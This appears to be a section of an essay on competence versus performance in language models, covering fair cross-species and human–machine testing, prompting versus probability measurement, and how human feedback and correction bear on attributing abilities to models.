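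Aletheia produced 13 good answers among 200 candidates, so without the mathematicians who checked its work, a reader who picked a candidate at random would have had a 6.5% chance of finding a good one. Those 13 proofs were already correct before the experts checked them, but anyone who wanted to use the results needed the checking to know which ones to trust.

Clark and Chalmers's argument fits the engineer best, because the agent uses the engineer's advice during the task. It fits the raters poorly, because their work caused the model's ability but isn't part of it. A model doesn't consult them when it answers, just as an adult doesn't consult a primary school teacher when doing sums. Rogers's claim also has limits. Facts don't always have to come from people, because a program that runs code or checks a proof can give a model information that no person had. The prompt also can't be the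 only thing that matters, since different models give answers of different quality to the same prompt.

Writers on hidden labour are often concerned with responsibility rather than competence. *lessons from emily bender*, a list of points taken mainly from interviews, includes Bender's warning that the appearance of full automation can hide the people whose labour and choices make a system work, and so weaken scrutiny of who is responsible. This can be true even if the model works well without them. Whether a contractor deserves better pay, or a company deserves blame for a harmful answer, doesn't depend on whether the competence lies in the model or in people.

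### Fair tests for different kinds of mind

All four readings require a way to tell whether a failure shows that an ability is missing. Psychologists have long faced this problem when studying infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends their solution, a "species-fair" test that allows for the limits of each kind of mind.

Babies look longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They drop toys as if they didn't know this, but only because their hands are clumsy. Chimpanzees' inability to speak English also perhaps has a physical cause, the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since signing had removed the main physical obstacle, his failure strengthened the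 case that chimpanzees lack the ability.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a test fair to both people and machines: give machines human limits, give people the machines' limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, some image-recognition programs labelled a pattern of black and white bars a crossword puzzle, which seems less bizarre given that they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance. But other differences remained. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at telling whether the shapes were the same.

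Prompting a language model can obscure what it knows. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, compares two ways to test a model's knowledge of English. One is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The other is to ask it which word is likely to come next, which also requires the separate skill of answering questions about language. Across tests of grammar, plausibility and word prediction in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The further a prompt was from simple word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probabilities. A wrong answer to a grammar question is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the grammar.

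Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two more obstacles in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. One is too little computation. An experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few internal steps it rated "jars" more likely, and after more steps it rated the correct answer, "glow sticks", more likely. The other obstacle is interference from memorised answers, which can persist after a small network has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic.

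Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method because it differs from the human one. How well it generalises to new cases matters more. A model that looks up sums in a giant memorised table can't add, since it will fail on any sum that isn't in the table, but a model that uses a general procedure can, even if the procedure is unfamiliar.

Good performance needs the same scrutiny. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes building simple systems that match a model's results, to show that those results don't require the ability people have inferred from them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the language model BERT, which often judged whether one sentence followed from another by checking whether they contained the same words. That rule wrongly treats "the cat chased the dog" as following from "the dog chased the cat."

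### When hidden competence explains nothing

Defenders of a model could use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, by saying that the right prompt, more time or better software would have revealed the ability. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction does not apply to language models. A person who misreads a difficult sentence can often work it out with more time, but a model given more time would only compute the same probabilities again. In his view, a model's behaviour, including its errors, therefore directly reflects its competence.

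*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes a similar argument using sentences such as "The horse the dog the boy owned chased fell". The usual explanation for why people struggle with these sentences is that they know the grammatical rule but run out of working memory. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, so there is little reason to credit the models with knowing a rule that their performance doesn't show.

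A model can also fail a task for reasons other than missing competence, though researchers have to show this for each task. In one study, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better. More computation also helps many models with mathematics and science.

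*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) argues against Chomsky that any evidence of a speaker's inner competence comes from performance. This is a good reason to require that a hidden ability be observable in some performance. Someone who claims that a model has a hidden ability should name what obstructs it, remove that obstacle without giving away the answer, and show that the model then succeeds on new questions. OpenAI's changes to the scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, which gave the model no hints about the games, came close to this standard.

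Claims can also fail under this standard, as they did for Nim. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model's failure shows it lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having that capacity. If the model still fails after researchers remove several plausible obstacles, "it might work with some other prompt" is no longer an equally good explanation.

### Students, editors and language models

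People also learn from text that others wrote, and teachers and editors correct their work. If needing past teaching showed that a model understood nothing, it would show the same about every trained accountant. But if an editor had to rewrite every page of a novel, it would be fair to doubt the novelist's skill. In both cases, competence depends on whether the learner can now do new work without the help.

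Critics also tend to judge models and people by different standards. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes what the philosopher Cameron Buckner named anthropofabulation, the tendency to compare machines with an idealised human. Critics attribute a person's slip to inattention but treat a model's slip as proof that it never knew the rule. A fair comparison would discount such errors for both or count them for both.

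But the comparison with people fails in several ways. Models need far more words than children do. Children also learn by interacting with others, and Bender points out that hearing a language on television or radio isn't enough for them to learn it. Much of a model's information about the world comes only from words. Agents narrow this gap a little, since an agent that deletes a file gets an error when it next tries to open it, although this feedback is usually text too.

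A colleague usually remembers a correction days later, but correcting a model in conversation doesn't change its weights, so the correction is lost afterwards unless the scaffold stores it or the developer trains on it. A company could therefore spend years correcting the same mistake without the model learning anything. If the developer does train on the correction, every copy of the model changes, which could fix the mistake for a hundred million users at once.

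The most important difference is that an exam designed for people is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than about a person's. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also summarise a contract, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They may not in a model, as the ABAB example shows, so testers have to check directly many things they would take for granted in a person.

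Bender thinks the comparison itself is suspect. People once explained the nervous system in terms of hydraulic machines, and later pianos and telephone wiring, and Bender sees the computer as the latest such metaphor. Marcus, who like Bender is one of the best-known critics of language models, disagrees. He wrote in 2015 that the brain is a biological computer. The comparison with students and editors only requires that we apply the same rules of evidence to people and models, so it doesn't depend on which of them is right.

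### What each reading predicts

Suppose a model has failed each of a set of ten-step problems 10,000 times. Researchers train it with feedback on other problems, then test it without human help on new problems of the same kind. A program judges the answers.

| Reading | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction hides a lack of understanding | The model improves only on problems much like the corrected ones, and gets worse when the wording changes | Steady success on unfamiliar problems in many wordings |
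| The ability was in the base model | A short, general prompt would have produced similar success without training | No prompt works on the base model within a large, fixed budget |
| Feedback creates abilities | The model regularly solves problems that it never solved before | It improves only on problems it could already sometimes solve |
| Competence belongs to people and model together | The model does much worse than when people were helping it | Its answers are just as good, and people are only less sure of them |

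More than one of these predictions can come true. A model might gain a new ability from feedback and still do better when an expert steers it. The results could also differ between tasks, so what an experiment finds for algebra might not hold for legal advice.

Bender's argument about form can't be tested by the scores, because it allows a system without understanding to pass any test. The clearest evidence against it would come from inside the model. If text carries no meaning, a model trained only on text shouldn't keep track of the things the text describes and use this to choose its words. Othello-GPT did something like this for a board game. Bender could reply that a list of moves is much simpler than a language, and answering that would require experiments on larger models.
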